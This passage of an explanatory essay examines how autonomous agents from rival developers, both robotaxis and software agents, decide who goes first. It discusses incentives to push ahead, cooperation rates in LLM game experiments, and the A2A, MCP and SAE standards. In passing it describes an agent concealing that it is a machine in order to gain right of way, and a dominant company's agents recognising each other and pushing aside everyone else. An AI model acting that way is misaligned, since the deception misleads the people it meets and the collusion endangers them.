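This is highest at *p* = (3 + 2*s*)/(30*s*), or at *p* = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. A company with all the traffic would have its agents go 17% of the time, and one with half of it would choose 27%. A company with less than about 11% of the traffic would have its agents go every time. Small newcomers therefore have more reason to push than a dominant company. A dominant company could avoid this limit if its agents recognised each other, used an internal rule among themselves and pushed everyone else.

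There is little evidence on whether developers respond to such incentives. Waymo made its cars more assertive in 2025, but it attributed the change to the needs of city traffic. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. Cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over successive small OpenAI models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over successive Google models. Twenty of the 25 models rarely took risks in a group of games that included Chicken.

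These results show that a developer can't count on a rival's agent behaving the same way after an update, so an agent tuned to push past one version may collide with the next. They don't show that agents are generally becoming more assertive, and cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma isn't the same as giving way.

### Courtesy to people, rules between machines

One proposal is for agents to stay courteous towards people but follow a fixed rule when they meet each other. People usually take the initiative when a machine waits, and they can't be expected to know the machines' rule. Machines can follow even an arbitrary rule exactly. A fixed rule also removes the reward for pushing ahead, because an agent that goes out of turn causes a collision.

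The main difficulty is telling people and machines apart. If the agent with priority mistakes its partner for a person, both wait. An agent that makes this mistake 5% of the time will cause a standoff in 5% of the meetings in which it has priority. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because an agent that takes a person for a machine may go, expecting the person to follow a rule they have never heard of. Agents should therefore apply the rule for machines only when they have proof that the other is a machine, and they need a way to resolve the standoffs this caution causes.

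An agent could also abuse the arrangement by hiding that it is a machine. If machines give way to people, a driverless car that appears to have a human driver will get through more often. People are also often present when two machines meet, and a pedestrian who has learned that driverless cars always wait might step out just as one goes ahead under a rule that only the cars know.

The arrangement suits software agents better than cars. A program can prove its identity with a cryptographic key, and two programs can finish their exchange before any person gets involved. But agents often act for people, so a rule that always favoured the same agent would always favour the same client. A new random draw for each encounter would avoid that.

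### What the existing standards cover

The best-known standard for communication between agents from different developers is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google contributed and the Linux Foundation now hosts, according to the project's description. An early version of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists its main goals as enabling agents to discover each other's abilities, agree on the form of their exchange, manage shared tasks and pass information securely. The list doesn't include deciding which of two agents goes first when both want the same thing.

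A later copy of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* gives the agents roles within a single request. The client sends the request, and the server processes the task. Two agents could use these roles to break a tie, for instance by letting the client's claim come first. But if they send each other requests at the same moment, each is the client in one exchange and the server in the other, so the roles no longer break the tie. Web browsers have the same problem when two of them send each other call offers at the same time.

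The protocol already settles one small choice, which is how one agent contacts another. Each agent publishes a "card" that lists the ways to contact it in order of preference. According to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, the client takes the first entry it can use and gives up if there is none. This works because only one side's order counts. Most of the changes the guide lists between the 2025 versions and version 1.0 concern addresses, command names and task-state labels.

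The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an AI application to tools and data. Here, too, one side sends requests and the other responds. If two applications want the same tool at once, the tool or the service behind it has to put their requests in order.

Under the American message standard for connected cars, each car broadcasts a "basic safety message" about ten times a second with its position, speed and heading. This helps cars detect each other, but two cars at a narrow gap can usually do that already. SAE International, an engineering standards body, distinguishes four levels of cooperation between road users: sharing status, sharing intentions, seeking agreement and following instructions. Sharing intentions isn't enough to break a tie, because both cars may announce that they will wait. Seeking agreement can break it if one car proposes an order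 and the other accepts, but the cars still need a way to handle proposals sent at the same time.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that there were no established standards or mature practices for managing the risks of multi-agent systems. Their paper, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, covers only agents controlled by a single organisation, which can assign priorities itself, and leaves agents from separate organisations to later work.

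### Who could set a rule?

When software agents compete for a resource, its owner can often set the rule for who gets it. A restaurant's booking system, for example, can accept the first request for a table and reject the second. The agents' developers don't have to agree on anything, because the system puts the requests in order. This doesn't help when the agents must agree on something that no server or owner controls, such as which of them will edit a document first.

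The organisations that maintain the protocols could cover such cases. A2A, for example, could include a field for conflicting claims and a standard way to draw a winner. On the road, traffic authorities are best placed to set a rule, because their rules bind every company, including those that would rather push ahead than give way. A state regulator that licenses robotaxis could also require a common rule for narrow gaps. The companies could agree on one themselves, but each would prefer a rule that favours its own cars, and a newcomer might not sign.

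It matters more that developers use the same rule than which rule they choose. Claude's and GPT-5.2's tunnel programs each contained a sensible rule, but together they never got through the tunnel. Two companies that each publish their own rule could have the same problem.

A shared rule would help little at first, because it works only when both agents have it. If 30% of agents follow the rule, about 9% of random meetings are between two followers. That share rises to 49% when 70% of agents follow it, and to 81% when 90% do. Older protocol versions also stay in use for years. The Agentic AI Foundation guide shows an agent offering both A2A 1.0 and the older 0.3 so that clients of either version can reach it.

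Early adopters therefore need a backup for partners that don't have the rule. If a double start causes only a brief delay, a fair coin is a good backup, since it has a 50% chance of working in each round with any partner. If a double start could cause a crash, the agent also has to be able to stop in time and back off before it tries again.

Developers would have to test all of this against agents they didn't build. Claude's tunnel programs always succeeded with their own counterparts, and the fault appeared only in cross-play. A regulator or standards body could run such tests by collecting agents from every developer and pairing them in both roles, without any company having to show its code to a rival.
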